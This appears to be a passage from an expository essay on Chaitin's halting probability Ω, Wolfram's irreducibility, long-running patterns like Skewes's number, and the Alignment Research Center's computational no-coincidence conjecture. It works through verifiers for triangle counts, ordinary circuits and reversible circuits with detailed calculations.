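Gregory Chaitin makes a more radical claim about a number he calls Ω, the probability that a computer running a randomly chosen program eventually stops. A coin toss determines each bit of the program as the computer reads it, so a k-bit program that stops contributes 2⁻ᵏ to Ω. In *The Limits of Reason*, Chaitin (2006) gives the example of a computer on which only the programs 110, 11100 and 11110 stop. Its Ω is 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 3/16, or 0.0011 in binary.

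Anyone who knew the first N bits of Ω could work out which programs of up to N bits ever stop. In the example, someone who knew the first four bits could run all the programs side by side and add up the contributions of those that had stopped. Once the total reached 0.0011, no other program of four bits or fewer could ever stop, because it would add at least 1/16 and push the total above Ω. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine in every case whether another program will stop, so no program can compute all of Ω.

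Chaitin (2006) explains in *The Halting Probability Omega* that computing any N bits of the halting probability Ω takes a program of about N bits, and that proving what they are takes axioms containing about N bits of information. He concludes that the bits are "true for no reason (no reason simpler than they are)". In *The Limits of Mathematics*, he calls them true by accident.

A few bits are exceptions. Calude, Dinneen and Shu, in *Computing a Glimpse of Randomness*, worked out the first 64 bits of Ω for one machine by combining computer programs with proofs. *Exact Approximations of Omega Numbers* (2006) notes that nobody can compute more than finitely many bits of any Ω exactly, and that for some machines it is provably impossible to compute even one.

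Chaitin presents Ω as a refutation of Leibniz's principle of sufficient reason, which says that everything true is true for a reason. Gowers's principle is much weaker because it covers only surprising truths. If the ten-thousandth bit of Ω is 1, that is no more surprising than a coin landing heads, so under Gowers's principle it doesn't need a reason.

Chaitin's result limits how surprising the bits of Ω can be. Suppose that 60% of the first million bits were 1s. A sequence with this bias can be compressed, so a program of about 971,000 bits could print it. This would contradict Chaitin's result unless the result's allowance for shorter programs, which depends on the programming language, exceeded 29,000 bits. The allowance can be that large in a contrived language. For example, if every program had to begin with the same thousand bits, Ω would begin with a thousand zeros, but the design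 of the language would explain them.

Chaitin also gives examples of statements that are almost certainly true but that a given theory provably can't prove. He calls a program elegant if no shorter program in the same language has the same output. Let P be a program that searches through every proof in some theory until it finds one showing that a program longer than P is elegant, and then produces that program's output. If P ever succeeded, it would be a shorter program with the same output as an elegant one, which is impossible. A reliable theory therefore can't prove that any program longer than P is elegant. A similar argument shows that it can't prove that any particular very long string of bits is incompressible. Yet fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. If someone produces a long string by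 tossing a coin, there is therefore an excellent reason to believe that it can't be shortened by much, even though the theory has no proof of this.

### Computations without shortcuts

Stephen Wolfram argues that many simple processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method predicts the outcome much faster than running the process step by step. One of his examples, Rule 30, starts with a row containing a single 1 among endless 0s. Each cell in the next row is left XOR (center OR right), where left, center and right are the three cells above it. The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and nobody knows a shortcut for computing its later entries.

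Chaitin's *On the Principle of Sufficient Reason* contrasts Wolfram's deterministic approach with Ω. The millionth entry in Rule 30's middle column follows from the rule by a long calculation, but most bits of Ω don't follow from anything simpler than themselves.

One reader of the Alignment Research Center's post objected to the principle by citing Wolfram's view that most truths about computations have no better explanation than "we checked". On this view, mathematicians think otherwise only because they choose to study beautiful questions. A typical truth of this kind would be that an arbitrary machine runs for a very long time and then stops.

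Turing machines, simple model computers that read and write symbols on a tape, provide a good example. With two symbols and five internal states, there are 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, possible machines. One of them, discovered in 1989, runs for 47,176,870 steps on a blank tape and then stops. Anyone who had watched it for 40 million steps might have concluded that it would run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration proved that none of the other machines runs longer before stopping.

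The machine runs a game like Conway's. Starting from 0, it replaces 3m with 5m + 6 and 3m + 1 with 5m + 9, and it stops when it reaches a number of the form 3m + 2. The sequence runs 0, 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on until it stops at 12,284. If each number has a one-in-three chance of having the stopping form, the chance that none of the thirteen numbers between 0 and 12,284 has it is about one in 200. With trillions of machines to choose from, one run this long can happen by chance, without any further reason.

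### Patterns that break

When a pattern holds for a long time and then fails, both the holding and the failing might seem to be coincidences. One commenter on *A Challenge From Dyson* noticed that 2⁹, 2¹⁹, 2²⁹ and so on begin with a 5, and wondered whether every power of 2 that begins with a 5 has an exponent ending in 9. This is true up to 2⁶⁹, but 2⁷⁹ begins with a 6, and 2¹⁰² begins with a 5. Another commenter explained that adding ten to the exponent multiplies the number by 1,024, slightly more than 1,000, so the leading digits rise slowly from 512 until they pass 600.

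The most famous case concerns the number of primes up to x. The standard estimate is the logarithmic integral li(x), which adds up the chance, 1/ln t, that each number t up to x is prime. It has been too high in every case anyone has computed. For instance, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below 10¹², and li(10¹²) is too high by 38,263. Yet in 1914 John Littlewood proved that the number of primes overtakes the estimate infinitely often. In 1933 Stanley Skewes, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, showed that this first happens somewhere below e^(e^(e^79)), a bound known as Skewes's number. Later calculations suggest it happens near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

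The long run of overestimates comes from the squares of primes, as Chebyshev's bias does. For x = 10¹², these squares should make the estimate too high by about 39,249, which is half the number of primes up to a million. The actual excess is 38,263.

The same theory explains the failure. The count of primes also fluctuates, as a sum of many waves that usually partly cancel out. Littlewood showed that the waves sometimes line up well enough to overcome the bias. Rubinstein and Sarnak estimated, under assumptions like those they used for Chebyshev's bias, that the primes are ahead for only about one part in four million of all x on a logarithmic scale. So it isn't surprising that computers haven't found an example.

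### The limits of any fixed system

A harder objection comes from Gödel's speed-up theorem of 1936, under which some statements have only enormously long proofs in one system of axioms but short proofs in a stronger one. Let S be a reliable system and consider the sentence "This sentence has no proof in S with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." If the sentence were false, S would contain a proof of something false, so the sentence must be true. One can prove it in S by checking every text below that length and finding that none is a valid proof, but any proof in S needs at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.

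The reader who cited Wolfram argued that some patterns last a very long time before breaking and some truths have only astronomically long proofs, so it would be an enormous coincidence if the two never occurred together. The Alignment Research Center answers that a reason need not be a proof. Gödel's example supports this, since anyone who trusts S can see in a few lines why the sentence is true. The reader replied that any system for judging heuristic arguments must also have blind spots.

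ARC responded with the counting rule, which limits the principle to coincidences much rarer than we would expect given the number of equally simple statements. This deals with the Turing machine and the individual bits of Ω, but it requires a sensible way to assign probabilities. Calude asks what probability Dyson's "chance" refers to. Aaronson asks whether any mechanical procedure could decide what counts as overwhelming statistical evidence for an arbitrary claim.

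The rule also doesn't remove the blind spots. Suppose H is a program that judges heuristic arguments, and consider the claim "No text of up to a million bits makes H accept this claim." If H never accepts a false claim, then this one is true, and no such text can make H accept it. Stating the claim takes little more than the code of H, perhaps 50,000 bits, but the claim covers more than 2^1,000,000 texts. If we gave each text even a tiny independent chance of making H accept the claim, the claim would look far less likely than 2^(−50,000), so under the counting rule it should have a reason. The reason is that H is reliable, but H can't accept that reason.

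This example is compatible with Gowers's principle, which requires only that each outrageous coincidence have some reason. The objection is a bigger problem for ARC's conjecture, which requires a single verifier that can recognize a reason in every case. ARC does allow its verifier to make mistakes, though. In the discussion of its post, ARC says that the verifier only has to detect structure that could cause the surprising property, and that a circuit built to defeat a particular verifier would have plenty of structure.

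The trick in the claim about H also can't easily be reproduced in a circuit. The verifier has to read the whole circuit, so it takes at least as many steps as the circuit has gates. A circuit that simulated the verifier running on the circuit itself would generally need more gates than it has. This answers the most direct version of the objection, but the verifier could still fail on some circuits in other ways.

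## Triangle counts and ordinary circuits: the earlier versions and why they were dropped

ARC tried three simpler formal versions of Gowers's principle before settling on reversible circuits. One was true but too easy to be interesting. The other two, about ordinary circuits, fail for reasons unrelated to whether explanations exist.

### How many triangles would be a coincidence?

Take three groups of n points, called vertices, and join any two vertices from different groups with probability about 1/√n. A triangle is three vertices, one from each group, that are all joined to each other.

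Suppose n is 10,000 and each possible edge is present with probability 1/100. About 3 million of the 300 million possible edges will be present. There are 10¹² ways to choose one vertex from each group, and the chance that all three edges are present is one in a million, so the expected number of triangles is a million. In general, the expected number is about n^1.5.

The variance is also of order n^1.5. If the triangles were independent, the variance would be close to the mean. It is roughly four times that because two triangles can share an edge, which makes them more likely to occur together. With n = 10,000, the standard deviation is about 2,000.

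ARC counts a graph as an outrageous coincidence if it has at least about n^(1.75+ε) triangles, where ε is any fixed positive number. The standard deviation is about n^0.75, so such a count is about n^(1+ε) standard deviations above the mean. If triangle counts followed a normal distribution, the chance of a count this high would be about e^(−n^(2+2ε)/2). There are only 2^(3n²) possible graphs, so for large n we shouldn't expect even one of them to have so many triangles. This is the counting rule from the discussion of π, applied to graphs. For n = 10,000, it gives a threshold of roughly 42 million triangles.

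Yet we can build such a graph by dividing each group of 10,000 into 100 clusters of 100, matching each cluster with one cluster in each of the other groups, and joining two vertices exactly when their clusters match. Every vertex then has 100 neighbors in each of the other groups, which is the average for a random graph, and the graph still has 3 million edges. But it has 100 × 100³ = 100 million triangles.

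The tiny probability is therefore only a heuristic estimate. *refuting NCP*, a set of informal notes on ARC's conjecture, points out that this is essential, because if the true probability were small enough to rule out every surprising graph, the claim that they all have explanations would be vacuously true.

### The proposition

For any ε > 0, there is a verifier V that reads a list of the graph's edges and an advice string π, runs in time proportional to the number of edges, and has two properties:

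- If a graph has at least about n^(1.75+ε) triangles and n is large enough, some π makes V accept. This π is no longer than a fixed multiple of the number of edges.
- The probability that a random graph has any π that makes V accept tends to zero as n grows.

Without the time limit, V could ignore the advice and count the triangles. For example, it could take each vertex in the first group and check every pair of its neighbors in the other two groups. With n = 10,000, this takes about 100 million checks, compared with 3 million edges. In general, it takes about n² steps, while the list has only about n^1.5 edges. *Approximately Counting Triangles in Sublinear Time* (Eden, Levi and colleagues, 2015) cites a classic method that lists every triangle in any graph with m edges in about m^1.5 steps, or about n^2.25 here.

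### Why it is true

The proof writes the number of triangles as the trace of a product of matrices. Call the groups X, Y and Z. Let A be a matrix with a row for each vertex in X and a column for each vertex in Y, with a 1 wherever an edge joins the two and a 0 elsewhere. Let B be defined the same way for Y and Z, and C for Z and X. Each entry of AB is the number of two-step paths from a vertex in X through Y to a vertex in Z. Multiplying by C adds a third step back to X, so each diagonal entry of ABC is the number of three-step paths that return to their starting vertex, which are triangles. The sum of these diagonal entries, tr(ABC), is therefore the number of triangles.

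V first counts each vertex's neighbors in each of the other groups. If any count is more than twice its expected value, V accepts immediately. V can do this because large random graphs almost never have such a vertex. In the remaining graphs, every vertex has at most twice the expected number of neighbors in each of the other groups.

Let p be the probability of an edge, and let D be the table C with p subtracted from every entry. Then

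tr(ABC) = p × (number of paths from X through Y to Z) + tr(ABD).

The first term is the number of triangles we would expect if C's edges were unrelated to A's and B's. The check on neighbors limits this term to at most about n^1.5, so in a graph with n^(1.75+ε) triangles, nearly all the triangles must come from the second term.

To limit the second term, we need two measures of a matrix's size. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a table of 0s and 1s, this is just the square root of the number of 1s, so it is about n^0.75 for both A and B. The operator norm, written ‖D‖, is the largest factor by which D can stretch a vector. Equivalently, it is the largest possible value of uᵀDv, where u and v are lists of n numbers whose squares add up to 1. A standard inequality gives

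tr(ABD) ≤ (Frobenius norm of A) × (Frobenius norm of B) × ‖D‖.

It holds because tr(ABD) is a sum of products of entries of A and BD, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most the product of their Frobenius norms. Multiplying B by D stretches each row of B by a factor of at most ‖D‖.

The product of the two Frobenius norms is about n^1.5, so if the graph has n^(1.75+ε) triangles, ‖D‖ must be at least about n^(0.25+ε). But in a random graph, random matrix theory gives ‖D‖ ≈ 2√(np), which is only of order n^0.25.

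The advice is a pair of lists, u and v, for which uᵀDv is large. V computes this value by multiplying the numbers that u and v assign to the two ends of each edge between Z and X, adding up these products, and subtracting p × (sum of u) × (sum of v). It also checks that the squares of the numbers in each list add up to at most 1. V accepts if the value exceeds n^0.25 × log n, which for large n lies between the two cases. In a random graph no advice can reach this threshold, because ‖D‖ is the maximum of uᵀDv over all lists that pass the check. Each number needs only a few digits, so the advice is short enough.

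In the clustered graph, one can assign 1/100 to every vertex in half of the clusters and −1/100 to the rest, giving matched clusters the same sign. Each of the million edges between Z and X then joins two vertices with the same sign and contributes 1/10,000, for a total of 100. Both lists add up to zero, so there is nothing to subtract. In a random graph of this size, the largest possible total is about 20. The advice is a real explanation here because it shows how the vertices are grouped. The inequality is also nearly exact, since it allows at most 1,000 × 1,000 × 100 = 100 million triangles beyond the expected number, and the graph has 99 million more than expected.

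### How much does the advice help?

The advice is mostly unnecessary if the verifier can toss coins. After checking that no vertex has too many neighbors, the verifier can choose a random vertex in X, along with one random neighbor in Y and one in Z, and check whether an edge joins the two neighbors. An edge joins them 1% of the time in the random graph with n = 10,000, about 42% of the time in a graph with 42 million triangles and ordinary numbers of neighbors, and always in the clustered graph. A few hundred attempts are enough to distinguish these cases.

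Eden and colleagues developed a general sampling method for a graph with n vertices, m edges and t triangles. It takes about

n/t^(1/3) + m^(3/2)/t

steps, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on the desired accuracy. The main difficulty is that a few vertices may belong to a huge number of triangles, so a simple average over random vertices can be far off. The method identifies these vertices and gives the triangles they share with other vertices more weight there. For m = n^1.5 and t = n^1.75, it takes about n^0.5 steps, which is much less than it takes to read the graph.

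Sampling has a small chance of error on any graph, whereas ARC's proposition requires V to accept every surprising graph when given the right advice. Even so, the advice doesn't save much work. A computer can find suitable lists u and v by starting with a random list and repeatedly multiplying it by D and its transpose, which usually takes a number of passes through the edges proportional to log n.

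The time limit also depends on how the graph is presented. *refuting NCP* describes a verifier without advice that accepts if any vertex has too many neighbors and otherwise checks every pair of neighbors. This takes about n² log² n steps, which is much more than the length of the edge list but only slightly more than the size of the full table of n² possible edges between two groups. If V received the table instead of the list, a time limit just above linear would no longer rule out counting.

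Another proposal in the notes was that the advice could list triangles for V to spot-check. It was withdrawn because, although examples can support the claim that a graph has many triangles, ARC wants to explain why something never happens, and no collection of examples can show that.

### Polygons and permanents

Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the proposition from triangles to polygons with k sides. They arrange k groups of n vertices in a cycle and allow edges only between neighboring groups. A polygon with one vertex in each group is a closed path around the cycle, so the number of these polygons is tr(A₁A₂…Aₖ), where Aᵢ describes the edges between group i and the next group. They again subtract the average from each matrix and bound what remains by multiplying norms. If there are far too many polygons, at least one matrix must have an unusually large norm, and a pair of lists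 can show which one.

They also proved a version for permanents. The permanent of an n × n matrix is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc, while the more familiar determinant is ad − bc. Computers can find determinants quickly, but Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent is at least as hard as any combinatorial counting problem (Aaronson, *Avi Wigderson's "Permanent" Impact on Me*).

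A polynomial-time verifier therefore can't be expected to calculate the permanent. But a large permanent can still have a simple explanation. For example, the absolute value of the permanent of an n × n matrix M is at most ‖M‖ⁿ, so a sufficiently large permanent requires a large norm. So short advice can be enough to explain a quantity's most extreme values even when the quantity is very hard to compute in general.

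ARC concluded that neither setting was rich enough. There are many ways to build a graph with too many triangles, but in the triangle proof V only has to check for an abnormal number of neighbors or a large norm. If every surprising property reduced to one or two statistics like these, the no-coincidence principle would be true but not very deep.

### Circuits that always output 1

Circuits can have a much wider range of structure. The Alignment Research Center notes that many mathematical statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, can be written as claims about circuits. For Goldbach's conjecture, the circuit takes numbers k, p, q, a and b and outputs 1 if p + q = 2k and ab equals neither p nor q. The conjecture is that for every k above 1 there are p and q for which the circuit outputs 1 for all a and b above 1. Each size of k requires a separate circuit.

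ARC's first attempt used circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and the surprising property was that the circuit always outputs 1. For example, a circuit could read three positive whole numbers x, y and z and output 0 only if x³ + y³ = z³. It always outputs 1 because Fermat's Last Theorem is true for cubes, so a full explanation would need to include some mathematics.

As in ARC's published conjecture, the verifier had to accept every circuit with the property, given suitable advice, and reject 99% of random circuits. A random function of n bits outputs 1 on every input with probability 2^(−2ⁿ), which seems small enough to count as an outrageous coincidence.

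However, random circuits don't behave like random functions. Suppose a circuit consists of many layers of equal width, and each gate applies AND or OR to two random bits from the previous layer, after randomly negating each of them. Run the circuit on two different inputs and compare the results layer by layer. If a fraction δ of the bits in one layer differ, a gate in the next layer has a chance of 2δ − δ² of receiving at least one bit that differs. Half of the time, this doesn't change its output. The expected fraction in the next layer is therefore

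δ − δ²/2.

If half of the bits differ between two inputs, 3/8 differ in the next layer and about 2% differ after a hundred layers. Eventually no bits differ, and every later layer is then the same for both inputs. In a sufficiently deep circuit this happens to every pair of inputs, so the output is constant.

About half of these circuits always output 1. V would have to accept all of that half while rejecting 99% of random circuits, which is impossible, so the conjecture would be false. But that wouldn't be evidence about whether surprising properties have explanations, because a property shared by half of the circuits isn't surprising.

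*Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines* (Mozeika, Li and Saad, 2020) studies which functions random layered circuits compute when the layers are extremely wide. If every gate is an AND gate and half of the initial bits are 1, the fraction of 1s falls to a quarter in the next layer, a sixteenth in the layer after that, and 2⁻¹⁰²⁴ after ten layers. Circuits of AND gates therefore converge to a single function, as do circuits of OR gates. Deep random neural networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, also end up computing only constant functions if the final output is rounded to a bit.

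But this doesn't happen with every kind of gate. A majority gate with three inputs outputs whichever bit is more common. If one of its inputs changes, its output changes about half the time. Each bit feeds three gates on average, so a small difference between two inputs to the circuit grows by about half with each layer. Mozeika and colleagues find that deep circuits of majority gates are equally likely to compute every Boolean function, provided the first layer includes the input bits, their negations and the constants 0 and 1.

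This result applies in the limit of infinitely wide layers. It can't be exactly true of circuits of polynomial size, because there are far fewer such circuits than the 2^(2ⁿ) functions of n bits. Still, it suggests that a careful choice of gates could prevent random circuits from becoming constant, and ARC allows for this.

A better choice of gates wouldn't solve the second problem. V can run the circuit on a hundred inputs and accept if it outputs 1 every time. V will accept every circuit that always outputs 1, while a circuit that behaves like a random function has only a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of passing. V can use the same hundred inputs for every circuit, because the 99% requirement applies to random circuits, not to circuits designed to pass.

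This verifier would wrongly accept a circuit that outputs 0 on one input in a million, but the conjecture allows this as long as such circuits are rare. It would also accept the circuit about cubes without advice about Fermat's theorem. The conjecture would therefore be true even if many circuits always output 1 for no reason.

### Circuits that never output zero

ARC then tried circuits that turn 2n bits into n bits. The property was that no input gives an output of n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs, and a random function sends each of them to the string of zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. We would therefore expect about 2ⁿ inputs to give zeros, and the chance that none of them does is

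(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

If n is 100, this is e to the power of about −10³⁰. A circuit with a million gates takes fewer than 50 million bits to describe, so by the counting rule we shouldn't expect any circuit of this size to have the property by chance.

Sampling is no longer enough, because all-zero outputs are too rare. With n = 100, a random function outputs all zeros on only about one input in 10³⁰, so the verifier needs information about how the circuit works.

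*steelmanning heuristic arguments*, an essay by a former intern at ARC, gives an example of a useful clue. Suppose the last output bit depends on only three of the input bits. Those three bits have eight possible settings, so if the rule connecting them to the output is random, the chance that the output bit is always 1 is 1/2⁸, or 1/256. If it is always 1, the circuit can never output all zeros. Knowing that the last bit depends on only three inputs therefore raises the estimated probability that the circuit never outputs all zeros from e^(−2ⁿ) to at least 1/256. The clue makes this property much less surprising, though it doesn't prove that the circuit has it.

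This version still has the problem that deep random circuits tend to become constant, and here the effect is even worse. If a circuit gives the same random n-bit output for every input, that output is all zeros with probability only 2⁻ⁿ. Nearly all such circuits therefore have the property that was supposed to be outrageous, and V can't accept them all and still reject 99% of random circuits.

So many circuits never output zeros because their layers gradually destroy the differences between inputs. Since there is a reason for this behavior, it doesn't contradict Gowers's principle. The mistake is in using random functions to estimate how random circuits behave. ARC's published conjecture avoids this by using reversible circuits, in which different inputs always produce different values at every layer.

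### What a good formal statement needs

The property must be outrageous by the counting rule, but some objects must still have it, or there would be nothing to explain. The probability estimate behind the rule must also be roughly right for typical objects, and both versions with ordinary circuits fail this last requirement.

The verifier also needs enough time to check an explanation, but not enough to determine directly whether the property holds. It is hard to set a time limit that meets both requirements for triangle counts. With circuits that always output 1, a hundred test runs are enough for a direct check. If the verifier must instead look for an extremely rare output, at least simple sampling would take too long.

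Finally, the class of objects must allow many different kinds of structure. This requirement is harder to define and is largely a matter of judgment. The conjecture from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't require the advice to describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense, so some verifier might satisfy it by an unexpected trick. ARC thinks its conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for an unsatisfying reason, and says it would revise the statement if someone found a clever verifier based on sampling.

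## The reversible-circuit conjecture

ARC's published conjecture concerns reversible circuits on 3n wires. Such a circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The Alignment Research Center conjectures that there is a polynomial-time verifier V that reads a circuit and an advice string π and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, some π makes V accept. The length of this π is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit.
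- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

Property P is the outrageous coincidence here, and π is supposed to give the reason for it.

### What the conditions require

The smallest case is n = 1, a single gate on three wires. P requires that none of the four inputs ending in 0 give an output ending in 0. Those inputs must therefore map to the four outputs ending in 1, which leaves the outputs ending in 0 for the other four inputs. So the gate has P exactly when it always flips the last bit, which is a one-sentence explanation for every gate that has P. Each group of four can be arranged in 4! ways, so 4! × 4! = 576 of the 8! = 40,320 possible gates have P, or one in 70.

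This case also shows that the conjecture can't apply to tiny circuits, because V would have to accept one gate in 70, more than the 1% the second condition allows.

One program V has to work for all circuits, while π can be different for each. If we could choose V after seeing the circuit, we could write a program that accepts that circuit. V also has to run in polynomial time, so it generally can't try every input. A circuit with n = 100 and a million gates has about 10⁶⁰ inputs that end in 100 zeros.

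The advice π can only help V to accept. The second condition requires V to reject a random circuit whatever advice it receives, so V cannot rely on π to include an input ending in n zeros whose output also ends in n zeros. One such input would prove that the circuit lacks P, and V could check it quickly, but these inputs are too rare for V to find by sampling. V therefore has to reject by default and accept only when π provides sufficient grounds.

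The second condition applies to all random circuits, including any that have P. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* uses a slightly weaker wording, in which V must reject 99% of the random circuits that lack P. ARC's wording implies this one. V accepts every circuit with P, so if it accepts at most 1% of all random circuits, leaving out those with P can only reduce that share.

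The two wordings differ in practice only if P is fairly common. If 5% of random circuits had P, no verifier could satisfy ARC's wording, but one might still satisfy the weaker wording. ARC's Jacob Hilton accepts either wording. He thinks it very likely that only a tiny fraction of random circuits have P, and says that otherwise ARC would have to abandon the conjecture, because P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence.

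### ARC's random circuits

The Alignment Research Center suspects that the exact distribution of random circuits doesn't matter much, as long as the circuits are deep enough to mix their bits thoroughly. For concreteness, it proposes circuits with n² layers of n gates each. Each gate has three inputs and three outputs, and in every layer the 3n wires are randomly assigned to the gates, with each wire entering exactly one gate. Each gate is equally likely to be any of the 40,320 bijections on three bits.

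With n = 4, for example, the circuit has 12 wires and 64 gates, arranged in 16 layers of four. One input bit can affect at most three wires after the first layer, nine after the second and all 12 after the third. The circuit therefore has many more layers than it needs for every input bit to influence every output bit.

### How unlikely is property P?

ARC estimates the chance of P by treating a random circuit as a random permutation of the 2³ⁿ strings. There is good evidence for this assumption, though no proof. Of all the inputs, 2²ⁿ end in n zeros, and each of these has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. As with ordinary circuits that never output zeros, we should therefore expect 2ⁿ such inputs, and if we treat them as independent, the chance that there are none is

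(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

The approximation works because 1 − 2⁻ⁿ is very close to e^(−2⁻ⁿ).

For n = 4, there are 4,096 strings, 256 of which end in four zeros. Each of those has a 1/16 chance of giving an output that also ends in four zeros, so we expect 16 of them to do so. If the outputs were independent, the chance that none does would be (15/16)²⁵⁶, or about one in 15 million. The simpler formula e⁻¹⁶ gives one in 9 million. The exact figure for a random permutation is lower, about one in 26 million, because no two inputs can share an output. Each input whose output doesn't end in four zeros leaves fewer such outputs for the rest. For large n, the exact probability is only about a factor of e smaller than e^(−2ⁿ).

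The estimate also explains why the circuits have 3n wires. With only 2n wires, 2ⁿ inputs would end in n zeros, and on average one of them would give an output ending in n zeros. P would then hold by chance with probability about 1/e, or 37%.

The same problem affects a version of the conjecture for neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose as the surprising property that a network's n outputs are never all negative. In their formal statement, the network also has n inputs, each 1 or −1, so there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of making all n outputs negative. If the outputs behave as though independent, about 37% of random networks have the property, so no verifier can accept all of those while rejecting 99% of random networks. The use of n inputs looks like a slip, since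 Aaronson describes a version with 2n input bits in *Theory and AI Alignment*, and that version doesn't have this problem.

### Are there enough circuits for a coincidence?

By the counting rule, P is outrageous only if we shouldn't expect any circuit to have it by chance. In ARC's model, there are (3n)!/(6ⁿ × n!) ways to divide the 3n wires into n groups of three in each layer, and 40,320ⁿ ways to choose the layer's gates. Raising the product of these two numbers to the power n² gives the number of circuits.

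| n | Gates | Possible circuits | Estimated chance of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 10^362 | 10^−7 |
| 8 | 512 | 10^3,188 | 10^−111 |
| 12 | 1,728 | 10^11,350 | 10^−1,779 |
| 16 | 4,096 | 10^27,907 | 10^−28,462 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 10^56,033 | 10^−455,391 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the number of circuits expected to have P by chance. This number is enormous for n = 12 but only 10^−555 for n = 16, so from that point on, chance alone shouldn't produce any examples. (If we number the gates in each layer and count every numbering as a different circuit, this starts at n = 17 instead.) Increasing n from 16 to 20 roughly doubles the exponent in the third column but multiplies the one in the fourth by 16.

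The conjecture also covers circuits with many more gates than ARC's random ones, and a large enough class of circuits must contain some that have P by chance. But this requires about e^(2ⁿ) different circuits, and so circuits with close to 2ⁿ gates. V has time to run a circuit that large on all 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, since this takes time roughly equal to the cube of the number of gates. So when circuits are large enough that we should expect some to have P by chance, V can check P directly, without being given a reason why it holds.

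### A flipped wire

Circuits with P do exist for every n. The Alignment Research Center's example is a circuit that applies a NOT gate to every wire, so an input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n ones.

This shows that e^(−2ⁿ) can't be the true probability of P. One can build this circuit in ARC's model from one layer of gates that each flip all three of their bits, with gates that do nothing everywhere else. For n = 16, ARC's procedure produces exactly that circuit with probability 10^−27,907, which is larger than the estimate of 10^−28,462 for all circuits with P combined. The estimate describes how likely P would be if the circuit had no relevant structure.

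Most of the NOT gates are unnecessary, because flipping just one of the last n wires is enough. Suppose every gate on that wire either always keeps its bit or always flips it, regardless of the other two bits. If the number of flips is odd, a 0 on that wire comes out as a 1, so the output doesn't end in n zeros. The rest of the circuit can be arbitrarily complicated, and the other wires can depend on this one.

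We can work out how often this happens in a random circuit. A gate that keeps the bit must send the four strings with a 0 on that wire to each other, in one of 4! ways, and do the same with the four strings that have a 1. That makes (4!)² = 576 gates. Another 576 gates always flip the bit, as in the case n = 1. A random gate is therefore suitable with probability

2 × (4!)² / 8! = 1,152 / 40,320 = 1/35.

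The wire passes through n² gates, and when all of them are suitable, the number of flips is odd half the time. The probability that a random circuit has P is therefore at least ½ × 35^(−n²).

For n = 7, this is about 10⁻⁷⁶, still less than the chance estimate of 10⁻⁵⁶. For n = 8, it is 10⁻⁹⁹, compared with a chance estimate of 10⁻¹¹¹, and for n = 16, it is 10⁻³⁹⁶, compared with 10⁻²⁸⁴⁶². So in larger circuits, P arises for this simple reason far more often than by chance. A typical circuit with P may have an equally obvious reason, but the conjecture also covers the least typical circuits.

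The advice for such a circuit is just the wire's number. V follows that wire through its n² gates, checks each one and counts the flips. If the count is odd, this proves that the circuit has P.

If the count is even, the same structure makes P less likely. A 0 on the wire always comes out as a 0, so every output has one of the n required zeros. We should then expect 2ⁿ⁺¹ inputs to give outputs ending in n zeros, twice as many as before. A sensible verifier would therefore count the flips before accepting. The conjecture doesn't strictly require this, because circuits of both kinds are so rare that V could accept them all and stay well below 1%.

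### A circuit that leaves the first n bits alone

The Alignment Research Center also describes a circuit that has some relevant structure but not enough to guarantee P. The circuit does nothing with the first n bits and has no discernible structure on the other 2n. Whether an input gives an output ending in n zeros then depends only on the middle n bits, so there are just 2ⁿ cases to consider instead of 2²ⁿ. Each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving such an output, so the chance that none does is

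(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2ⁿ) ≈ 1/e.

About 37% of these circuits should therefore have P. V must accept all of them, but nothing in their structure distinguishes them from the other 63%. The difference lies in 2ⁿ separate outputs, far too many for π to list. The fact that a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged must therefore be enough for V to accept it, so V will also accept many circuits that lack P, which ARC considers inevitable.

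V is allowed these mistakes because such circuits are extremely rare. If one of the n wires shares a gate with two wires outside this group, only 24 of the 40,320 possible gates leave it unchanged and don't use it to change the other two. The probability per wire is highest when three of the n wires share a gate, in which case only one of the 40,320 gates leaves them all unchanged. This gives a probability of at most 1/34 per wire per layer, so the probability for the whole circuit is at most 34^(−n³). For n = 4, this is less than 10⁻⁹⁷.

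We can use the same calculation to work out how much structure V should require. If a circuit leaves the first k bits alone, we expect 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ settings of the remaining free bits to give outputs ending in n zeros. With n = 100 and k = 90, we expect 1,024 of them, and the chance that there are none is about 10^−445. Although this chance is tiny, ARC's model contains more than 10^3,000,000 circuits that leave those 90 wires alone, so many of them should have P by chance. V will have to accept all circuits of this kind based on that observation.

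With k = 50, we expect 2⁵⁰ such settings, or about 10¹⁵. The chance that there are none is so small that, even among the roughly 10^8,400,000 circuits in the model, none should have P by chance. If a circuit that leaves 50 wires alone has P, there should be some further reason, and V can reject the circuit unless π gives that reason.

### What it means for V to accept

V's acceptance of π does not prove P. The Alignment Research Center describes a valid π as providing "compelling evidence" that P may be true. In the example with n untouched wires, π would raise the estimated probability of P from e^(−2ⁿ) to 37%, which is enough for π to be valid.

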